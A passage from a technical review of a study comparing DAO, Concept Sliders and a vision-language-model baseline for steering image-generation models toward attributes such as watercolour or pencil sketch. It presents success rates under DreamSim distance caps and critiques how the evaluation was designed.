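Here $\bar d$ is the average DreamSim distance, and $s_i$ is 1 if picture i shows the attribute and 0 if it does not.

This design tests both criteria at once. A method must use one adapter at one strength for all 32 prompts, so an edit that suits only some pictures will fail on the others. Raising the strength to fix those failures changes every picture more and soon exceeds the cap. An edit with many side effects also reaches the cap before the attribute appears reliably. An edit that does nothing stays within any cap but has no successes.

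The table gives the success rates in percent, in the order vision-language model, Concept Sliders and DAO.

| Attribute | DreamSim up to 0.3 | Up to 0.4 | Up to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watercolour | 28 / 19 / 84 | 41 / 100 / 91 | 41 / 100 / 97 |
| Minimal composition | 41 / 44 / 31 | 56 / 66 / 66 | 66 / 66 / 66 |
| Sepia | 16 / 3 / 28 | 69 / 66 / 69 | 84 / 91 / 84 |
| Ink drawing | 0 / 0 / 34 | 0 / 0 / 34 | 0 / 59 / 88 |
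| Anime | 0 / 0 / 22 | 0 / 38 / 69 | 0 / 69 / 78 |
| Golden-hour light | 38 / 34 / 44 | 38 / 69 / 75 | 44 / 69 / 75 |
| Pencil sketch | 0 / 0 / 22 | 3 / 50 / 72 | 3 / 88 / 97 |
| Rain | 9 / 34 / 59 | 12 / 66 / 66 | 12 / 66 / 66 |
| Average | 16 / 17 / 41 | 27 / 57 / 68 | 31 / 76 / 81 |

DAO does best for seven of the eight attributes under the tightest cap, where its average is more than twice that of Concept Sliders. The lead shrinks as the cap rises. At a cap of 0.5, it is about 14 pictures out of 256, which could easily be due to chance.

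The large lead at 0.3 may partly reflect the choice of test strengths. Yamamoto and colleagues tried six strengths for DAO, from 0.5 to 4, but only four for Concept Sliders, each double the last. If a slider barely produces a pencil style at one strength and exceeds the cap at the next, it scores zero even if a strength in between would have worked. Such gaps could explain the sudden jumps in the table, such as Concept Sliders' rise from 0% to 50% for pencil sketches. DAO's score for ink drawings also jumps, from 34% to 88%. Testing more closely spaced strengths would make the comparison fairer.

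Some of the successes might also have occurred without steering. The unsteered model is always one of the candidates, so its success rate could be as high as the lowest score in each row. For golden-hour light, up to 34% of the unedited pictures might already qualify, in which case DAO's 44% would be a small improvement.

The cap has two weaknesses as a test of isolation. It limits only the average change, so an edit could transform a few pictures completely and leave the rest nearly untouched. The requested change also counts toward the cap, as it would with any perceptual distance, and all eight attributes affect most or all of the picture. Even a perfect pencil sketch is far from the original photograph, so a changed face would be hard to detect from the distance. In one example, the vision-language model's adapter was supposed to simplify a scene but replaced it with a close-up of a glowing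 display. Smiles, glasses or earrings would be a harder test, since a perfect edit would be almost entirely small and local.

The transfer test is also less strict than it could be, because Yamamoto and colleagues chose the best strength on the same 32 prompts they used for scoring, though these prompts were new to the adapters. Choosing the strength on one set of prompts and scoring on another would fix this with little extra work. Yamamoto and colleagues also trained only one DAO for each denoising step they studied, used only one image model, and did not check the judge's answers against people's.

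Yamamoto and colleagues also looked for the parts of the model responsible for each attribute. They used DAO to rank 1,375 components, mostly individual attention heads, by their influence on an attribute such as the colour of a door, and then trained adapters on only eight components. Averaged over four edits, the adapters succeeded in 34% of pictures when trained on the top eight components for the target attribute, 17% when trained on the top eight for a different attribute, and 8% when trained on eight random ones.

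Some components are therefore specific to one attribute, while others are shared. One component in the first block ranks highly for several attributes, including artistic style and colour saturation. Shared components could cause entanglement, but the published success rates don't show whether they do, because they measure only how often the target attribute appeared.
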